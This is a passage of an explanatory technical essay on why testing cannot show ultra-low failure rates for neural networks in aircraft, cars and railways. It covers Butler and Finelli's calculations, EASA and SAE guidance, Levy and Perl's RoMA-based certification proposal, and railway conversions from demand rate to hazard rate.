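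Goldman and Tsotsos argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that collecting more images can't solve this problem, because test images are not a random sample. Dataset builders choose the classes and the number of images in each, then fill these quotas from search engines or their own cameras. The error in the measured accuracy depends on whether they tend to pick images that are easy for the model, which nobody can tell from the sample alone. In the worst case, the error doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If the correlation between being picked and being easy is about 0.1, a sample of half of all possible images is no more accurate than 100 images drawn at random. The best reply builds on an exception that Goldman and Tsotsos allow. A hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year can treat them as a random sample of its own X-rays, provided that they don't change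 much from year to year. Many protective functions also work in one place. The recycling plant could save every image from its camera and draw test images at random, and the zero-failure rule would then apply to that belt for as long as the waste stayed the same. A carmaker can't do this before a launch, because the cars will go to places where none of its cameras have been.

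## From failures per input to failures per flight hour in aircraft control

The ImageNet studies count failures per image, while aviation targets limit failures per flight hour. A flight control computer processes new sensor readings ten or more times a second, so even a tiny error rate per input adds up over a flight.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets the strictest aviation targets. They had conventional programs in mind, but their calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so it applies equally to a neural network.

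### From one input to a whole flight

Let p be the probability that the software gives a wrong output for one input, K the number of inputs per hour, and t the length of the flight in hours. P is the probability of at least one wrong output during the flight, which Butler and Finelli count as a system failure.

A flight contains Kt inputs. As in the zero-failure rule, the software handles all of them correctly with probability (1 − p)ᴷᵗ if failures are independent, so

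P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ.

When p is tiny, this is almost exactly 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ. Solving for p gives the failure probability per input that a target allows:

p = −ln(1 − P) / (Kt).

For small P, −ln(1 − P) is nearly equal to P, so an engineer can divide the target by the number of inputs.

In Butler and Finelli's example, the target failure probability is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the system receives 10 × 3,600 × 10 = 360,000 inputs during the flight, so p can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one wrong output in 360 trillion. This is ten times stricter than the usual aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight *hour*, which would allow 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴.

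The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the flight and that inputs fail independently, but neighbouring camera frames tend to fail together. It also counts every wrong output as a failure, whereas many control systems can tolerate one bad value because the next one arrives a tenth of a second later.

### Expected test times

If the software only just meets its target, testers will see a failure after 1/p inputs on average. Butler and Finelli assume that each test takes 0.1 seconds and calculate the expected time to that failure for systems that receive inputs at different rates. The last column of the table below compares the speed of testing with that of real operation.

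| Inputs in service | Expected test time | Test speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years | 1 |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years | 10 |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years | 600 |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years | 36,000 |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years | 864,000 |
| 1 per month | 16 days | 26 million |

Test speed accounts for the whole difference between 1.14 million years and 16 days. Butler and Finelli consider the lower rows optimistic, because a slower system usually has more to compute for each input, which makes each test longer. Testers also need time to check whether each answer is right. They can't choose the input rate, which for digital flight control is at least about ten inputs a second.

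These are average waiting times. A test that ran for 1.14 million years without a failure would support the target with only 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would take three times as long.

### Why the frame rate cancels

Suppose the target is a failure rate of λ per hour, which allows a failure probability of λ/K per input. For 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires about 3 divided by that probability, or 3K/λ inputs. In real time, K inputs take one hour, so the test takes

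(3K/λ) / K = 3/λ hours.

The required test time does not depend on the input rate. A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on one machine, whether the camera takes ten frames a second or a hundred. At the higher rate, the system must process ten times as many frames correctly, but the camera collects them in the same time.

Large frame counts can therefore seem more impressive than they are. At ten frames a second, a billion consecutive correct frames take about 28,000 hours, which supports a failure rate of roughly 10⁻⁴ per hour.

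Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough. For Butler and Finelli's target, 10,000 copies would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. This implies about 10⁸ hours of flying. The target is therefore sensible for a manufacturer, but testing it would take as much flying as 30 such fleets do in their lifetimes.

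### Testing faster than real time

If a test runs s times faster than real operation, the test time falls from 3/λ hours to 3/(λs) hours. This can make testing practical for a function that rarely has to act, because testers can skip the time between demands, as they did with the Sizewell B simulator.

Suppose an aircraft has an emergency function that must act about once a month, and a wrong activation does no harm. A target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour then allows the function to fail on about 7 × 10⁻⁷ of demands. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, it would have to handle about 4.1 million simulated emergencies without a failure. If each takes a minute, 100 simulators could finish in a month.

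For a function that acts on every frame, supplying enough suitable, correctly labelled images is harder than processing them. At ten frames a second, 3 × 10⁹ hours contain about 10¹⁴ frames. If one processor can classify 10,000 images a second, 1,000 processors could classify them all in about four months. But recording that many images in flight would take the original 3 × 10⁹ hours, and replaying one recorded hour a thousand times adds no evidence about the other hours.

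A simulator can generate new images quickly, but the result depends on how well they match reality. The bound can't be lower than Vincent and colleagues' margin for that mismatch. Nobody could establish a margin near 10⁻¹⁴ per frame without real data on the same scale.

### Extrapolation and redundancy

Engineers have also tried to infer more from a short test by fixing each fault as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as testers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

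Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on how often the redundant programs fail on the same inputs. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If all three fail on the same inputs, the rate is 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour, more than 300,000 times higher.

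The evidence is against the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this can happen even if the programmers made different mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. For example, a runway in fog would presumably be hard for any neural network.

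Testers could measure the rate of shared failures directly, but they would have to test the complete system for as long as before. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the true rate of shared failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and testers would most likely see none in a 100-year test.

### Confidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini make a parallel argument with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

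t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a failure during the next ten-hour flight is still about 1%. For an even chance of another 10⁹ hours without failure, the observer must already have seen 10⁹ failure-free hours. This is a third of the earlier figure because an even chance is less demanding than 95% confidence.

Assessors do have an opinion before the test, since they know who wrote the software and how. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula allows for this. In its simplest version, prior evidence counts as b extra hours of failure-free operation, and the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours of testing becomes (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). But an assessor who wants an even chance of a million more failure-free hours, and can test for only 1,000, needs prior evidence worth 999,000 hours, so nearly all the confidence comes from the assessor's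 opinion before the test.

A developer's track record can't justify an opinion that strong. If a development method has succeeded on all of n previous products, and the assessor had no view of it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, this is about 95%, even if someone could show that all 20 products met an ultra-high target. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with a failure-free test helps, but not dramatically.

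### Exhaustive tests and proofs

For some small functions, engineers can test every possible input instead of sampling. A function that takes two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion inputs, and a computer that checks a million a second would finish in about 72 minutes. The result has no ε or δ, because the engineers know exactly which inputs fail.

Testing every possible input works only if the output depends on the current input alone and each answer can be checked reliably. Some neural networks in aviation may qualify, because they replace a slow calculation or a large table and take only a few numbers as input. Networks that take camera images do not, because there are too many possible images to test. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions.

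A mathematical proof can cover a set of inputs too large to test. Littlewood and Strigini object that the proof may contain a mistake, though they expect better techniques to make this much less likely. Their more serious objection is that a proof concerns a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of none that qualified.

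Proof and testing can also support each other. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a program has no faults, and a long test suggests that any faults would make it fail about once in a million hours. The average failure rate is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, a hundred times lower than the test alone supports. For simple programs, this is probably the best reply to the 1993 papers. It helps little with a vision system, because nobody has a formal definition of what a runway looks like in every possible image, and some errors are almost certain.

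### Development rigour instead of a failure rate

Butler and Finelli saw two options, neither of them appealing: relax the requirement to a level that testing can reach, or stop trying to measure whether software meets it. Aviation had in effect already chosen the second. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour for civil aircraft excluded software faults, and they considered this exemption unreasonable when engineers put numbers on the other risks.

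Regulators ask for development as rigorous as the DAL requires, rather than a measured failure rate. According to *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023), the developer follows an agreed method, called a means of compliance, to show that the design meets the requirements for that level. For software, this usually means satisfying the objectives in DO-178C.

Careful development can find faults that testing would miss. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A test would almost never trigger one of these faults, but a reviewer reading the code might spot it. But nobody can show that a given amount of rigour produces a given failure rate, for the same reason that nobody can measure the rate directly.

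Machine learning removes much of what this approach relies on. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers can't trace a network's weights back to written requirements. Checking whether tests have run every part of the program also becomes nearly worthless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Regulators have responded by asking for statistical evidence again, alongside new rules for development.

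### Generalisation bounds in EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. Objective LM-04 in EASA's guidance calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. A generalisation bound is a limit on how badly a model may perform on inputs it has not seen. Developers typically support this bound with extensive tests on varied data and with theoretical analysis, for example of the model's complexity.

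A test on fresh data gives the simplest bound of this kind. If a frozen network classifies a million independent images without an error, its error rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per image with 95% confidence. At ten images a second, this bound allows up to about 0.11 errors per flight hour, or one every nine hours. The target for a major failure condition, which corresponds to DAL C, is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The developer would therefore need to show that other parts of the system, such as a filter, a second sensor or the pilot, stop all but about one error in 10,000 from causing the failure condition.

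EASA's guidance connects the DAL to the evidence through the list of objectives. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA considers a component developed at DAL D that must now meet DAL C. The developer must work out which additional objectives apply and whether the existing records satisfy them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no scale that assigns a higher DAL to a tighter bound, but they do report that EASA will initially accept no machine learning components at DAL A or B.

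How to produce an acceptable bound is also unsettled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. EASA's MLEAP research project looked for practical ways to demonstrate generalisation, among other things, and EASA acknowledges in its summary of the project that efficient and practicable methods need more research.

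In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance for comment, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. The announcement mentions no numerical link between bounds and DALs. EASA is also turning the earlier guidance into regulation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March, but had not responded to them as of September 2026. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

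### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the seventh draft. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and don't change afterwards, and it excludes anything above DAL C. Within that range, the severity of a failure determines which objectives apply and what records the developer must produce.

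The presentation describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error, which leaves room for a statistical bound. But it also treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These positions are hard to reconcile, but one possible reading is that the model is "correct" if it meets a performance requirement that allows some errors. The allowed error rate would then have to come from the safety analysis of the whole system, and the presentation gives no formula for deriving it from a DAL.

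The committee excludes DAL A and B because the technology is new. The limit also happens to fall near the point where real-time testing becomes impractical. The table applies the zero-failure rule to each level's target at 95% confidence and assumes that a system receives ten inputs a second and that one wrong output causes the failure condition.

| Level | Target per flight hour | Allowed per input | Failure-free hours | Time for 100 aircraft, 3,000 hours a year each |
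|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAL D | 10⁻³ (for reference) | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| DAL C | 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| DAL B | 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁷ | 100 years |
| DAL A | 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10,000 years |

A manufacturer could run a new model silently on 100 aircraft for a year, compare its outputs with what happened, and collect direct evidence for a DAL C target. The manufacturer would still have to meet the development objectives, because passing such a test isn't enough to achieve a DAL.

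The committee had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft concentrates on the development process and doesn't cover the finished model enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants developers to set requirements for several properties of each model, including expected error and statistical confidence, and then show that the deployed system meets them. Developers could use ε and δ to express the error and confidence requirements, but the FAA hasn't prescribed values for them either.

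The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, beginning with less critical functions. For example, it has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network replaces a slower algorithm, which should make its answers fairly easy to check. It is rated DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

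## A 2026 proposal to certify a braking camera at 10⁻⁹ per hour

European regulators don't yet accept machine learning at DAL A, the level that goes with 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying a neural network against the same figure in a car, where it would help decide when to brake for a pedestrian. Levy and Perl point out that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require high-risk systems to be safe but don't specify how often a system may fail or how to check.

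Levy and Perl's scheme, published in April 2026, has two stages. First, a regulator publicly sets an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, which is the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. The developer then runs two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which estimate an upper bound on the failure rate without access to the network's internals. The network passes only if this bound is no higher than the regulator's figure.

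### How RoMA and gRoMA work

Levy and Katz (2021) introduced RoMA, a method that measures how well a network handles small changes to one image. In their experiments, it made 1,000 copies of the image with random changes to the pixels and ran them through the network. For each copy, it recorded the highest confidence the network gave to any wrong label. A copy counted as a failure if this confidence was above 60%.

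Counting failures among 1,000 copies can't measure a rate far below one in a thousand. RoMA instead fits a normal distribution to the scores and calculates the share of the distribution above the threshold. In one example, the scores had a mean of 49.9% and a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so RoMA estimated that about 4% of copies would exceed it.

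The scores often don't follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. RoMA checks them with the Anderson-Darling test, and if they fail, it applies a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make their distribution closer to normal. If they fail again, RoMA gives no result. Levy and Katz tried the method on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories. Fewer than 13% of the photographs had normal scores before the transformation, but with it RoMA produced a result for about 90%. Average failure probabilities ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats.

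*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method to a whole category. It draws images from the category, discards any that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far this average may be from the true one.

Levy and colleagues tested 100 images per category and calculated that, for every category, the chance of the average score being wrong by more than 5 percentage points was below 0.16%. But Hoeffding's inequality needs limits that the scores cannot cross, as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. The only certain limits for a probability are 0 and 1. Levy and colleagues instead used a range of five standard deviations on either side, estimated from the scores. With limits of 0 and 1, the inequality would allow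 a 61% chance that the average was too optimistic by more than 5 points, so 100 images are far too few.

### The emergency-braking example

For the emergency brake, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, which is ten times stricter than the ASIL D target for random hardware faults. They treat it as a budget to divide among the conditions that could make the camera fail:

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | condition i) ≤ 10⁻⁹,

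where the weight ωᵢ is how often the car meets condition i. They list three conditions. Glare is common but brief, scratches on the lens are rarer but more likely to cause a failure, and thermal noise from an ageing sensor is always present and so has a weight of 1.

The proposal gives no numbers for the other two weights. If glare affected 5% of driving time and scratches 1%, and each condition got a third of the budget, the network's failure probability could be as high as 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ in glare, 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ with a scratched lens and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ under thermal noise.

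The developer would then take correctly classified images of pedestrians, add each kind of disturbance and run the tools. If the network failed, the developer would at least know which condition to work on. Levy and Perl describe the example as a proof of concept and report no results from an actual network.

The budget also mixes units. The target is per hour, but RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image, and multiplying that by a share of driving time still gives a probability per image. At ten images a second, a certificate for 10⁻⁹ per image would allow 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ bad images per hour. The sum would be a rate per hour if each weight were the number of encounters per hour and each probability were the chance of failure during a whole encounter, but the tools don't measure failures per encounter.

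One bad image rarely causes a crash. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), when a car approaches a stopped vehicle, an interruption in its braking becomes hazardous only after five frames, or half a second. Five misses in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but a scratch that hides a pedestrian in one frame will probably hide the same pedestrian in the next.

Other researchers have modelled the step from images to crashes. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses the frequency of dangerous situations and the duration of perception errors. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a detector's measured error rates with a model of the car's motion and braking to bound the probability of a collision. Levy and Perl's scheme would need a similar step before anyone could compare its result with an hourly target.

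### Errors that the certificate leaves out

The procedure starts from correctly classified images, so it doesn't count ordinary mistakes. A detector that missed one pedestrian in a hundred in perfect conditions could still be certified at 10⁻⁹, because the tools would discard every image it missed. The network in the gRoMA test misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, yet its robustness scores were between 99.52% and 99.91%.

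The 60% threshold hides more errors. In the example with a mean score of 49.9%, the fitted curve puts nearly half of the copies above 50%. A wrong label with more than half of the total confidence is the network's answer, so the network got nearly half of the copies wrong. RoMA counts only the 4% above 60%. Levy and Katz argue that a safety-critical system would warn its operator when confidence is low. That may be reasonable in a cockpit, but an emergency brake has to act before a driver could respond to a warning. Levy and Perl don't specify a threshold for the brake.

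### Hoeffding's inequality and the zero-failure test

Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a target of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires, but they don't give the number. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the inequality limits the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by ε or more to e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

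n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.01, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Even with that many images, the network passes only if the measured failure rate is zero, because the bound is the measured rate plus ε. The zero-failure rule needs about 4.6/ε images, or 4.6 × 10⁹.

| Target per image, at 99% confidence | Hoeffding's inequality | Zero-failure test |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10³ |
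| 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |

At 10,000 images a second, the zero-failure test for 10⁻⁹ would take about five days, and the Hoeffding version would take about seven million years. These times don't count the 1,000 copies of each image.

The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most. After n tosses of a fair coin, the measured share of heads has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many tosses, and n grows with 1/ε². Results vary much less when failures are rare. A zero-failure test only has to be long enough that a system with failure rate ε would almost certainly have failed at least once. Such a system fails nε times on average, so n grows with 1/ε.

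Budde and colleagues advise against using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate probabilities and recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which reduces to the zero-failure rule when there are no failures. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. But no developer could collect enough images to certify even a perfect model at a target of 10⁻⁹.

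The zero-failure test is feasible only by comparison. Even for a claim about the failure rate per image, it requires 4.6 billion independent, correctly labelled images, and copies of the same photograph don't count as independent.

### What a fitted tail assumes

Hoeffding's inequality covers only the error from averaging over a limited number of images. If RoMA's estimate for each image is slightly too optimistic, the average will be too, however many images the developer adds.

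The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy is a comparison with an exact method on six small networks in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025). The errors were at most 1 percentage point, and four of the six estimates were too optimistic. But an error of 1 point is ten million times the target of 10⁻⁹, and all six networks failed on more than 10% of inputs. On five networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the exact method hadn't finished after 24 hours, so RoMA's estimates couldn't be checked against exact results.

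They also used sentences with typing errors to test a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The estimate from a sample was 94.44%, against 94.61% for a complete count. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the target. The scores had also failed the normality test, so the result doesn't support using a fitted normal curve.

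On a normal curve, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 scores is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean. Beyond that, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Another curve could fit the same scores just as well. Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, and 1,000 scores drawn from it would usually pass a normality test. Yet its probability of exceeding six standard deviations is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 400 times the normal curve's.

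Satellite navigation engineers have met this problem in practice. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* that position measurements can look normal near the centre while errors beyond two or three standard deviations are more common than a normal curve predicts. Engineers therefore use deliberately pessimistic distributions, called "overbounds", to allow for these large errors, but RoMA makes no such allowance.

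Extreme value theory offers better ways to extrapolate. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) review methods that fit a curve only to the largest observations, so the middle of the data no longer determines the tail. These methods work because the tails of most common distributions approach one family of shapes. But the review also stresses that regions without data contain no information, so any guarantee there needs extra assumptions. CLEVER, an earlier robustness score based on extreme value theory, estimated a bound without proving it, and Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that the score could make networks look more robust than they were.

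Importance sampling avoids fitting a tail by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving each failure less weight to compensate. Levy and Katz object that a few samples with large weights can distort the result. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses this with an estimator that achieves a stated confidence with a limited number of simulations.

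### Choosing the target separately

The first stage of Levy and Perl's proposal is the more useful part and doesn't depend on their tools. If a regulator publishes the target before testing begins, the developer can't adjust it to suit the results, and anyone can repeat the test and challenge the certificate. A regulator could keep this stage and ask for a Clopper-Pearson bound in the second. It would also need to set the confidence level and say whether the target is per image, per encounter or per hour.

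One of the proposal's fallback options weakens this separation. If the scores don't look normal, the developer may narrow the input domain until they do and obtain a certificate for the smaller domain. The certificate would cover the conditions in which the method works, which may differ from those in which the camera will operate. Levy and Perl do require the developer to flag the excluded regions.

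They acknowledge other limits. The tools come from academic research, and industry hasn't adopted them. Random sampling may miss a narrow range of inputs on which the network fails badly, so an unsafe system could be certified. The certificate also doesn't cover conditions outside the chosen domain.

Perl had earlier co-written a more sceptical paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar et al., 2025). It argued that a model can pass a safety benchmark and still behave unsafely in use, with "no reliable way to quantify or bound that risk", because nobody knows which variables affect its output. The 2026 proposal partly avoids this objection by limiting its claim to stated disturbances. This can work for sensor noise, which engineers can measure and reproduce, but not for a pedestrian in an unusual costume, because adding noise to ordinary photographs won't produce one.

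## From missed signals and obstacles to a tolerable hazard rate on railways

Railway engineers can avoid the mixed units of Levy and Perl's budget by counting encounters. If they know how often a train meets an obstacle and what share of obstacles it misses, they can calculate how many it misses per hour and compare that rate with the tolerable hazard rate (THR).

No railway relies on such a calculation yet. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), writing from the train manufacturer Alstom in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, report that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it, and that models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, which falls short of the THRs. That is true of most functions, but comparing accuracy, which is a share of inputs, with an hourly THR requires a demand rate, meaning how often the function is needed. A detector that missed 1%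 of obstacles would meet a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour if the train encountered only one obstacle every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

### Demand rate times miss probability

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, give the basic conversion for a function with nothing behind it:

hazard rate = demand rate × pfd.

The highest pfd a target allows is therefore the tolerable rate divided by the demand rate. In a process-industry example from Lundteigen and colleagues, a valve must open when gas pressure in a drum gets too high, and a mechanical device backs it up. With two demands a year, the valve function may have a pfd of 5 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. With 20 demands a year, the limit falls to 5 × 10⁻⁴, or SIL 3. In both cases the valve function may fail once in 100 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is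 in the SIL 1 band. The SIL thus depends on whether the engineer uses the pfd column or the hourly-rate column, and Lundteigen and colleagues note that the process-industry standard, IEC 61511, allows either for functions with more than one demand a year.

The same division lies behind the sensor-based target in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, where Morikawa and Matsubara require the probability P of a correct measurement to satisfy

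P > 1 − L/D,

where L is the upper PFH limit and D is the number of demands per hour. The sensor specification, IEC TS 62998-1, also sorts sensors into performance classes with fixed values of L/D. Since L is 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3, the class value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ implies four demands an hour. For a train that meets an obstacle twice a day, the formula allows 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 48 times looser. A developer who copies the class value without checking the demand rate could end up with a target that is far too strict or, for a busier function, too loose.

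In their example, a network measures distances with normally distributed errors. An error probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a limit about 5.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the tail, as it did with RoMA. A zero-failure test would avoid that assumption, but would need 120 million demands without a failure to reach 95% confidence.

### When the conversion fails

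Some railway failures are dangerous even without a demand. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, give the example of a signal that shows green when it should be red. The wrong signal is itself the hazard, so its hourly rate is compared directly with the THR.

Multiplying the pfd by the obstacle rate can also give the wrong hazard rate when a failure goes unnoticed. Suppose a camera fails unnoticed once in a million hours on average, and staff test it every 1,000 hours. A failed camera stays in service for about 500 hours on average, so the pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁴. If an obstacle appears every 10,000 hours, the formula correctly gives a hazard rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If one appears every hour, the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is too high if the first missed obstacle reveals the fault and staff repair it, because the hazard rate then can't exceed the camera's failure rate of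 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) simulated this effect for a two-channel system in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*. At intermediate demand rates, the standard pfd formulas were much too pessimistic because they don't account for the failures that demands reveal, while the standard PFH formulas were too optimistic. Frequent demands cause less trouble with a learned detector's mistakes, because a mistake on one obstacle doesn't normally carry over to the next. Faults that do carry over, such as a dirty lens or a bad software update, need separate treatment.

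When a system has several chances to detect one object, its failure rate also depends on whether the misses are independent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a camera that warns pilots about "no entry" signs as they taxi. The safety analysis allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, which Pai halves to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because an aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average. The camera takes 12 images of each sign and must detect it in at least six. If the images fail independently, a miss rate of 10% per image gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, well within the limit. If all 12 always fail together, the probability is 0.1, which is 500 times the limit.

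Pai accepts that successive images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements, not to verify them. Pai's method needs 26,393 independent samples to check the miss rate per image at 99.9% confidence. A zero-failure test of whole encounters at the same confidence would need about 34,500 signs, only a third more, and would be valid however similar the images of each sign are.

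### Conformal boxes around French railway signals

On secondary lines in France, drivers still read signals beside the track. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) studies the first step in automating this task, finding the signal in a camera image. A detector draws a box around each signal, and the paper's conformal methods add a margin so that the box is likely to contain the whole signal.

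The dataset contained 3,414 images from videos of 41 railway lines, filmed from the driver's position. Three ready-made detectors were tested on 1,500 images after calibration on the other 1,914. Two of these detectors were also retrained on 1,414 images, which left 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The target was 90% in every case, but it referred to different things. The table gives the range of margins as "stretch", the square root of the ratio of the enlarged area to the original area. A box made twice as wide and twice as high has a stretch of 2.

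| What the 90% refers to | Detectors that could reach it | Average stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Detected signals that lie wholly inside their box | 5 of 5 | 1.33 to 1.96 |
| Images in which the boxes cover at least three-quarters of the signals | 3 of 5 | 7.74 to 25.96 |
| Share of signals covered, averaged over images | 3 of 5 | 2.49 to 13.92 |
| Share of each signal's area covered, averaged over images | 3 of 5 | 1.56 to 13.22 |

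The first guarantee has the smallest margins because it leaves out every signal the detector fails to find. The retrained YOLOv5m had the lowest stretch on this measure because, as Andéol and colleagues explain, it drew very few boxes but placed them accurately. It had the largest margins on the other measures, which count undetected signals. Two detectors couldn't reach 90% on those measures with any margin, because margins only enlarge existing boxes and these detectors drew none in too many images.

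The way the images were chosen probably makes all the detectors look better than they are. Andéol and colleagues ran a detector over the videos with a low threshold, kept the frames in which it detected something, and labelled every signal in those frames by hand. The signals it never detected, which matter most for a safety claim, could enter the dataset only if they shared a frame with something it did detect.

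### Per image, per signal or per signal passed

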